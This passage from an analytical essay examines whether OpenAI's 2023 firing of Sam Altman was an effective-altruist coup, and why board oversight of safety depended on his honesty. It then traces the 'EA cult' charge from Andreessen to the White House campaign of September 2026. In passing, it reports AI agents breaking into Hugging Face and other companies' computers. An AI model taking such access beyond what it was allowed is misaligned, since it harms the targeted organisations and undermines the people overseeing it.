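Altman told the jury, "I was not trying to deceive the board," and said he felt bad about the "misunderstandings", California Insider reported. Musk's lawyer named Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley as witnesses who had called Altman dishonest under oath. Altman replied that he did not know what they had said but disagreed, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026), and he attributed the firing to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. The jury did not have to choose between these accounts because it rejected Musk's claims after two hours on the grounds that he had sued too late, Fortune (2026) reported.

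There is only a little evidence that the directors wanted to slow AI down. At a staff meeting the day after the firing, Sutskever defended it as a way to ensure that OpenAI's artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at all kinds of tasks, would be good for everyone. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* reports that some employees took this to mean OpenAI was moving too fast. But he was roughly repeating the company's mission statement, as any director would have done.

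The appointment of Emmett Shear as chief executive is better evidence that the board wanted to slow OpenAI. As The Daily Beast points out, Shear had said in September 2023 that he would cut the pace of AI development from a ten to a two. But the directors had first appointed Murati, whom Shear replaced. She had been leading the development of OpenAI's technology, which made her an odd choice if they wanted a slowdown.

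The Daily Beast article attributes the firing to ideology mainly by elimination. Brad Lightcap, an OpenAI executive, had said that the firing was not a response to "malfeasance", so the article infers that the directors' real grievance must have been the speed of AI development. But the argument omits that Lightcap also ruled out safety practices as a reason in the same sentence, as Fortune (2023) reported that weekend.

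Toner and McCauley favour tighter control of AI. In a May 2024 article in The Economist, they argued that AI companies cannot be trusted to govern themselves, citing Altman's return to the board and the departure of senior safety staff from OpenAI. OpenAI's board replied that it also wanted effective regulation (Kachwala, 2024, *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members*). Toner and McCauley's views may well have made them less forgiving of Altman. WilmerHale's finding that removal wasn't mandatory suggests that a different board could have kept him, given the same evidence. This is the most plausible way effective altruism could have contributed to the firing, but it does not amount to a plan to slow AI down.

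### Whether they were willing to destroy the company

The best evidence for the harshest version of the claim is a remark by Toner. As Sutskever remembered it, OpenAI's executives told the board after the firing that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission, and Sutskever thought she had put it "even more directly than that". He could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but at that point he thought the answer was "definitely" no. Employees cited the remark in their letter calling on the board to resign.

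Toner had a point in principle. Obsolete explains that OpenAI's directors owed their duty to humanity, not to investors or employees. If that duty meant anything, there had to be some circumstances in which they should let the company fail. But a chief executive's lack of candour is not obviously one of them, and Toner's remark was reckless to make to executives who feared for their company.

The remark doesn't show that the directors had set out to destroy OpenAI. Toner made it after the vote, in response to a warning from the executives. WilmerHale found that the directors had expected the firing to ease problems among managers and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. Sutskever testified that he hadn't expected employees to "feel strongly either way". That was a serious misjudgement, but it is hard to reconcile with a plan to destroy the company. Fortune (2026) reported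 that he later told the jury he had backed Altman's return to save the company from destruction.

Critics also point to a paper Toner published in October 2023, about a month before the firing, which criticised OpenAI and praised its competitor Anthropic for releasing models more cautiously. Sutskever thought this "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a member of OpenAI's board. Toner's job as an academic was to study AI policy, but a director who publicly praises a competitor can expect objections from the board.

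Altman's response to the paper became part of the case against him. In *OpenAI #12*, the blogger thezvi summarises the journalist Keach Hagey's investigation of the firing for the Wall Street Journal. She found that Altman told Sutskever that McCauley thought Toner should leave the board because of the paper, but McCauley had said no such thing. The blogger, who strongly sympathises with the old board, considers this lie enough to justify firing Altman. Altman's attempt to remove Toner also gave her an ordinary reason to vote against him.

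The most suggestive evidence is Sutskever's testimony that, on the Saturday or Sunday after the firing, Toner told the other directors about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. The directors then held a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei. Anthropic's leaders were excited but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea, but he remembered the other directors as "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all.

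Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, used the deposition to connect the call to effective altruism. She had Sutskever confirm, as far as he knew, that Toner was linked to Daniela Amodei through Open Philanthropy and Karnofsky. The links are real and may explain why Toner trusted Anthropic's leaders, but they don't show that she fired Altman on their behalf.

Toner disputes Sutskever's account. "This part is false," she wrote after the transcript came out, in a post quoted by Marketing AI Institute. She said that she was not the one who made the call happen, and that he was wrong about the other directors' views. Sutskever testified that he didn't know whether Toner had approached Anthropic or Anthropic had approached her, so he didn't quite identify her as the person who suggested the merger, although the institute had reported that he did. They mainly disagree about how much support the idea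 had. Sutskever was recalling a conversation from almost two years earlier, and Eddy showed him no notes of it.

Even if Sutskever is right, a merger would have been a poor way to stop AI. Anthropic was also building some of the most capable models, and a merged company would have had more researchers and computing power than either had alone. The proposal suggests that some directors were willing to give up OpenAI's independence to find leaders they trusted. It also came after the firing, when the board needed a permanent chief executive.

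The charge that the directors were willing to risk OpenAI's survival is therefore partly true, at least of Toner once the crisis had begun. But effective altruists did not control the vote, and there is little evidence that any director voted to fire Altman to slow AI down, so the firing was not an effective altruist coup.

### Why honesty was a safety issue

Misconduct and safety are hard to separate at a company whose directors were supposed to keep a dangerous technology under control. Some of the board's defenders therefore go too far, such as the blogger thezvi, who insists that the firing was about ordinary misconduct and had nothing to do with safety.

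The independent directors had other jobs and were rarely at OpenAI's offices, so they relied on Altman to tell them what the company was building and what its tests had found. Lopatto (2026) reported from the trial that Toner testified making AI models was "more like alchemy than chemistry", with no clear-cut way to test whether they were safe. Because the tests were unreliable and the directors couldn't run them, a chief executive who misreported the results would remove most of the protection the directors had.

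Several of the complaints against Altman were of this kind. In the winter of 2022, he told OpenAI's board that the company's joint safety board with Microsoft had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. According to Hagey's reporting, which *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises, Toner found that the safety board had approved only one. Microsoft had also tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval, and Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors.

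Murati described a similar episode before the release of another model, GPT-4 Turbo. Altman told her that OpenAI's legal department, headed by Jason Kwon, had said the safety board didn't need to review it. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* reports that she answered "No" when a lawyer asked whether that was true. She had checked with Kwon, whose account differed from Altman's. This is also consistent with Altman's explanation that there were misunderstandings, though there would have to have been quite a few.

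David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the jury that a nonprofit board with OpenAI's mission could not accept a chief executive who skipped a safety review and misled colleagues about it, even if the model turned out to be safe. Musk's side was paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, and he was assuming that Musk's lawyers could prove the facts, but his reasoning doesn't depend on who was paying him. If the managers of a nuclear power station falsify an inspection report, its directors have a safety reason to fire them even if the reactor is running perfectly, and firing them would not show that the directors wanted to shut the station down.

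This also helps explain WilmerHale's finding that the board was not acting on concerns about product safety. The directors could think OpenAI's existing products were safe enough and still worry about relying on Altman's word about the safety of later ones. McCauley testified that doubts about the board's oversight were growing at a time when "the stakes" for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher".

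Altman had pointed to the board's power over him to reassure the public. "The board can fire me, I think that's important," he told Bloomberg in June 2023, as quoted in *Sam Altman's Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*. The directors could use that power sensibly only if he told them what the company was doing.

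## "EA cult", from commentators to the White House

Marc Andreessen called people worried about AI a cult in June 2023, five months before OpenAI's board fired Altman. Commentators on the right and the left have since used the word too, and in September 2026 a version of the charge reached the White House. The people who use the word don't all mean the same thing by it.

### What "cult" can mean

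In the strict sense, a cult is a group that controls its members. Foshaug's *What cults are* draws on books by Rick Ross, Robert Lifton and Margaret Singer, who all define cults by their behavior rather than their beliefs. Evidence of a cult would be a leader whom members obey, limits on whom they may see or what they may read, and punishment for leaving. A speaker on the podcast Clearer Thinking also lists unusual clothes and ways of living, but these are weaker evidence because monks and art students have them too.

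Many critics instead mean that effective altruists hold their beliefs on faith, without evidence, and shield them from criticism. If so, we would expect effective altruists to stay confident even as their predictions keep failing, and to be unable to say what would change their minds.

"Cult" can also mean just a small network whose members fund, employ and marry one another. Grant records, job histories and wedding announcements are enough to establish that. But such ties don't show that the members need rescuing, since family firms are small networks too and few people in them need it.

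### Andreessen and Spiked

Andreessen co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) splits supporters of AI regulation into "Baptists" and "Bootleggers", after two groups that favoured Prohibition in 1920s America. The Baptists sincerely fear a disaster, while the Bootleggers expect to profit from rules that keep competitors out. He argues that "AI risk" has become a cult that whips its believers into extremism and has attracted rich donors, including Bankman-Fried "until recently".

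His main evidence is a definition of millenarianism, the belief that some great event is about to transform society. He copies it from Wikipedia and inserts AI in square brackets, so that the "new, purified world" awaiting the believers becomes "AI bans". This fits poorly, because a world without advanced AI would be much like today's. The definition suits Andreessen's own hopes better. He promises every child an AI tutor offering "the machine version of infinite love", and thinks that AI replacing all human labour would produce "a material utopia".

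Alan Jacobs, a humanities scholar who annotated the essay, doesn't expect AI to kill everyone either, but he objects that shouting "YOU'RE IN A CULT" doesn't answer whether it will. Andreessen does answer that question earlier in the essay, before he brings up cults. He says AI is mathematics and code, so it isn't alive and can't want anything. He also reasonably asks what would falsify the fear of extinction.

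In the week of the firing, Orlowski called the whole movement a cult in *Sam Altman and the cult of effective altruism*, published on the British website Spiked. Khosla and Solana similarly used religious language about OpenAI's board. Orlowski asks readers to imagine a cross between QAnon, the conspiracy theory, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs. He says effective altruists gain status by outdoing one another's predictions of doom.

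Orlowski says it is "no overstatement" to call them a cult. His evidence is that some live together, some start businesses together, and Holden Karnofsky married Daniela Amodei (whom Orlowski calls "Daniel"). These facts only show a network, as do his figures on money, including an estimate that donors aligned with the movement had $46 billion available. His argument that the fear of AI is a delusion is just an assertion that the chance of a product like ChatGPT threatening humanity's existence is "nil". But most people in AI safety were worried about much more capable systems than the ChatGPT of 2023.

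### Torres and the castle

The philosopher Émile Torres used to defend effective altruism. In 2019 a colleague at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk called it "the devil". Torres strongly disagreed at first, but came to agree within months. In December 2025 Torres published a long essay arguing that the movement is a dangerous cult. Torres returned to the subject in September 2026 in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (Torres, 2026), before a stock market listing that Torres expected to bring effective altruists billions of dollars.

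Torres begins with "earning to give". MacAskill had written that people might do good by working for what he called "immoral organizations" and donating their pay, and Torres takes this to mean that a good enough result excuses almost anything. The best reply is that working a lawful job on Wall Street is very different from stealing customers' deposits. Still, Torres has found a weakness in earning to give, since a fraudster can easily use the same reasoning to justify theft.

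The next complaint is that MacAskill and others spread the story that Bankman-Fried lived modestly, when he had a $35 million penthouse and flew on private jets. Torres calls these lies intentional. But people whom Bankman-Fried had fooled about his accounts could also have been wrong about his lifestyle and repeated the story in good faith.

Torres also accuses MacAskill of hypocrisy. MacAskill said on television that he gave away half his income, but did not mention that rich friends had provided up to $10 million to promote his book, or that he celebrated its release at a restaurant where dinner cost $438 per person. His statement could still be true, because a publicity budget is not income, but this was a strange way for advocates of thrifty giving to spend money.

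Another complaint concerns the "castle", a manor house near Oxford that Effective Ventures, the charity behind the Centre for Effective Altruism, bought for about £15 million. The New Atlantis' *Shouldn’t charity serve the needs of recipients, not givers?* converts the price into 3,458 lives that malaria prevention could have saved. A charity that holds many conferences may save money by owning a venue, and can sell it later. But Torres says most effective altruists learned of the purchase only from a critical tweet Torres wrote, which suggests that the leaders knew it would look bad. Members then asked for an explanation on the movement's own forum, which people in a controlling group rarely dare to do.

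Torres aptly compares the movement's leaders to televangelists. But a televangelist can be a hypocrite without controlling anyone's life, and none of these complaints shows that effective altruism is a cult in the strict sense.

Torres also rejects accelerationism, and attacked both camps in the Truthdig essay on e/acc. Andreessen and Torres use the same word for much the same people but disagree about what those people are doing. Andreessen thinks they are holding AI back, while Torres calls Anthropic, which is building some of the most capable AI systems, "basically an EA organization".

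### Control, faith and friends

Effective altruism has no leader or spokesperson, according to a November 2026 AFP report republished by eNCA. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who heads Giving What We Can, thinks this is a good thing even if "sometimes the story doesn't get told". According to *how to prevent ea from ever turning into a cult*, the movement also has no initiation, no fee and no punishment for leaving, and anyone can read and criticise its ideas online. These are members' descriptions of their own movement, but the staff who walked out of Alameda in 2018 didn't need anyone's permission to leave.

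Leaving can be harder than this suggests. Someone whose employer, housemates and friends are all effective altruists could lose a job, a home and a social life at once, and may hesitate to complain about any of them. The New Atlantis mentions a 2023 TIME report of sexual harassment and abuse in one of the movement's group houses. A few small groups on the fringes of the Rationalist community also seem to have had domineering leaders who enforced conformity. These are good reasons to worry about particular households and groups, but they don't make a movement with tens of thousands of scattered members a cult.

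Andreessen's question about evidence is harder to answer, because nobody can safely test whether a far more capable AI would destroy humanity. But people can check some of the nearer predictions. Singer (2026), a philosopher who helped inspire the movement, points out in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* that effective altruists warned a decade ago that AI would not necessarily do what people wished. As confirmation, he cites the 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

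The break-in is evidence against Andreessen's claim that software must be alive to pursue a harmful goal, but it is far from enough to show that extinction is likely. "Faith" is a fair word for treating doom as certain, but not for thinking the risk is large enough to prepare for.

The charge is plainly true as a description of a network, and some of the movement's supporters have supplied the evidence. Scott Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism* (2023) lists two seats on OpenAI's board and "majority control" of Anthropic among the movement's achievements. Alexander also boasts that effective altruists controlled OpenAI "for one wild weekend", making the same mistake as the critics. He admits in a footnote that he isn't sure how to count Adam D'Angelo, without whom effective altruists had no majority on the board.

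In *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (Jacobin, 2026), Jacob Davis charges that the movement's money increasingly goes to other effective altruists. Manifund, a fundraising body linked to the movement, recently hired Caroline Ellison, the former Alameda chief executive convicted over the FTX fraud. But Robinson says global health still gets more of the movement's money than AI does.

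*AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California* (Gyges, 2026) goes furthest, treating nearly everyone in AI safety as a "smokescreen" for a core group around Eliezer Yudkowsky. Its claims about private lives are allegations and have no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. It has better evidence of Yudkowsky's influence. In 2023, Altman credited him with getting many people at OpenAI interested in human-level AI and with helping DeepMind raise money. Gyges also reproduces posts in which Roon, an OpenAI employee, mocks Yudkowsky's circle as a cult and then calls him "one of the most powerful philosophers of this century".

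Outsiders should give less weight to agreement among people this closely connected, including venture capitalists. Ten days after Andreessen's essay came out, a partner at his firm interviewed him about it on the firm's own podcast (Andreessen and Casado, 2023, *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado*).

### Alexander's defence

Alexander wrote a week after Altman's return, when most people online seemed to know effective altruism only for FTX and the firing. He opened with a list of contradictory insults. Socialists see effective altruists as hypercapitalists, while Silicon Valley sees them as communist bureaucrats. Some critics think they never have fun, and others think they spend all their time "feasting in castles".

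He then estimates that the movement had saved about 200,000 lives, mostly from malaria, and was saving around 50,000 a year. That is more than the United States would save each year by ending gun violence, curing AIDS and melanoma, and preventing an attack on the scale of 9/11. He also credits the movement with 25 million treatments for parasites, better conditions for 400 million chickens, and the founding of AI safety as a field. He considers the scandals "comparatively minor".

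The totals are rough, but Alexander shows how he reached them, and they rest mainly on calculations by GiveWell, a charity evaluator. They are good evidence that effective altruists have achieved something, but not that the movement isn't a cult, since a controlling sect can also do good. Alexander also writes that his first to "hundredth priorities are protecting this tiny cluster" of people and helping it grow, which is the kind of loyalty that makes outsiders uneasy.

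A commenter called elifland raised a different problem under a repost of Alexander's essay. Most of the movement's leaders think that AI and other threats to humanity's future matter most, so elifland argued that a case built largely on malaria can't show that the movement has done more good than harm. Alexander's list of achievements also includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method he describes as the key breakthrough behind ChatGPT. Someone who fears rapid progress in AI might not count that as an achievement.

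### The campaign of September 2026

The charge reached government when the heads of the leading laboratories called for slower development. According to *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026), on Monday 14 September Trump called their warnings part of a "sick conspiracy" and grouped the fear of AI with the Russia investigation and his impeachments. He also phoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, during an onstage interview and assured the audience that "the robots will not be taking over".

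Trump's adviser David Sacks had already blamed what he called a "Doomer Industrial Complex", and he and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the new warnings were a coordinated "psyop" tied to the election season. On the same Monday, Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the defence contractor Palantir, published the essay *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings* in The Free Press. Sankar (2026) calls effective altruism "the unseen force driving AI safety discourse" and likens its adherents to Lenin's revolutionary vanguard.

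The Pentagon joined in that week, posting "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology, Scribner reported. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described the administration as casting effective altruists "as the enemy". Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, used the label against Anthropic, whose relations with the administration had broken down earlier in the year. Forlini quotes him complaining of "sanctimonious rhetoric" meant to "strong arm the United States military into submission".

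A memo began circulating inside the White House the following week. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*, report that it was written by a political adviser to Trump who works outside the White House. The adviser writes that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". The adviser lists Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people who built the movement's network and calls their ties to it "The Anthropic knot". The memo also covers abortion, veganism and rights for "digital minds", but doesn't directly connect Dario Amodei with any of them.

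Curi and Caputo say the memo portrays the movement as "cultish", but the word does not appear in the lines they quote. Newspapers were blunter, and the New York Post wrote of a "wacky cult". Officials mostly spoke of an ideology, a hoax or a conspiracy, so they were accusing the movement more of being a network with a strange faith than of controlling its members.

The line about foreigners and shrimp has some basis. Effective altruists think a child's life in Malawi matters as much as one in Ohio, and some work on shrimp welfare. But their largest cause mainly benefits families. Singer replies that donors guided by GiveWell have sent $1.4 billion to charities that should save more than 340,000 lives.

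Besides Trump's allies, the critics included a Democratic donor with money in an AI company, who told Curi and Caputo that what effective altruists believe is "crazy" and that what they say about AI safety is "bullshit".

### Anthropic's denials

Anthropic has tried to distance itself from the movement. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology." Amanda Askell, a philosopher who joined early and helps write the principles that guide Claude, said effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization". Dario Amodei has insisted in interviews that he isn't a member.

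There is little reason to doubt them about what they call themselves, but their denials leave out much of the history. The AFP report on eNCA describes Dario Amodei as a key figure in the movement's early days. By Alexander's count, most of the trustees who controlled Anthropic in 2023 were effective altruists, although he couldn't tell whether Amodei was one. The company also had good commercial reasons to play down the connection. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and White House officials had already advised against a meeting with Trump because, as one of them put it, "Dario's a little too weird".

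### October to December

Trump soon softened his tone on AI, though not on regulation. On 4 October he announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force". In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). Later that month he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

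Criticism of effective altruists, however, continued. In November the AFP report on eNCA still mentioned "bitter criticism from the Trump administration", and press attacks came from both left and right. Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argued in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, in the left-leaning New Republic, that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement to justify an oligarchy. On 6 December, Atwell (2026) attacked its ethics in *The Inhumanity of Effective Altruism*, on the conservative site Townhall. Robinson told AFP that the scrutiny had made people "curious to learn about us", and that the movement was "on an up" after several bad years.

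### From "cult" to "hoax"

Even if the critics are right that effective altruism is a cult, it doesn't follow that the danger from AI is a hoax, any more than it followed from Bankman-Fried's fraud. John Q (2023), in *In defence of effective altruism*, calls "someone bad asserts p, therefore p is bad" the worst form of ad hominem argument.

The two accusations also conflict, because a hoaxer knows the story is false while a cult member believes it. Andreessen writes of his Baptists, "strap them to a polygraph, they really mean it". In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic over the risk of extinction, two months before his equity vested. Goertzel (2026) argues in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* that an organised network of effective altruists stage-managed the publicity, but grants that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt". A critic could still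 claim that cynical leaders are misleading sincere followers, but would need evidence that the leaders privately disbelieve what they say.

The charge weakens the argument that AI is worth worrying about because many people worry about it. If a thousand people got a belief from the same few friends, their signatures are little better evidence than the friends' opinion. That is a reason to look at what people outside the circle think. Alexander names Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, and Yoshua Bengio among those who have endorsed AI safety. He credits the movement with building up the field to the point where they endorsed it, so their views may not be wholly independent of the movement, though both were well qualified to reject the idea.

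Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, which shows that the worry has spread far beyond effective altruism, a movement of tens of thousands. The poll doesn't show that the worry is correct, because most respondents have no special knowledge of AI and majorities have often been wrong about technology. It also doesn't show where respondents got the idea, and Sankar could reply that effective altruists spent years and a great deal of money spreading it.

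Singer makes too much of similar figures, citing as a sign that the administration is out of step a poll in which more than two-thirds of Americans were concerned about the pace of AI development. That is a point about politics, and people can dislike the pace of AI because of jobs or electricity bills without expecting extinction. Forlini reports that hostility to AI seems to have grown since the administration began attacking effective altruism. The campaign may have backfired, but Americans were also reading that autumn about AI agents breaking into companies' computers, which may have added to the hostility.
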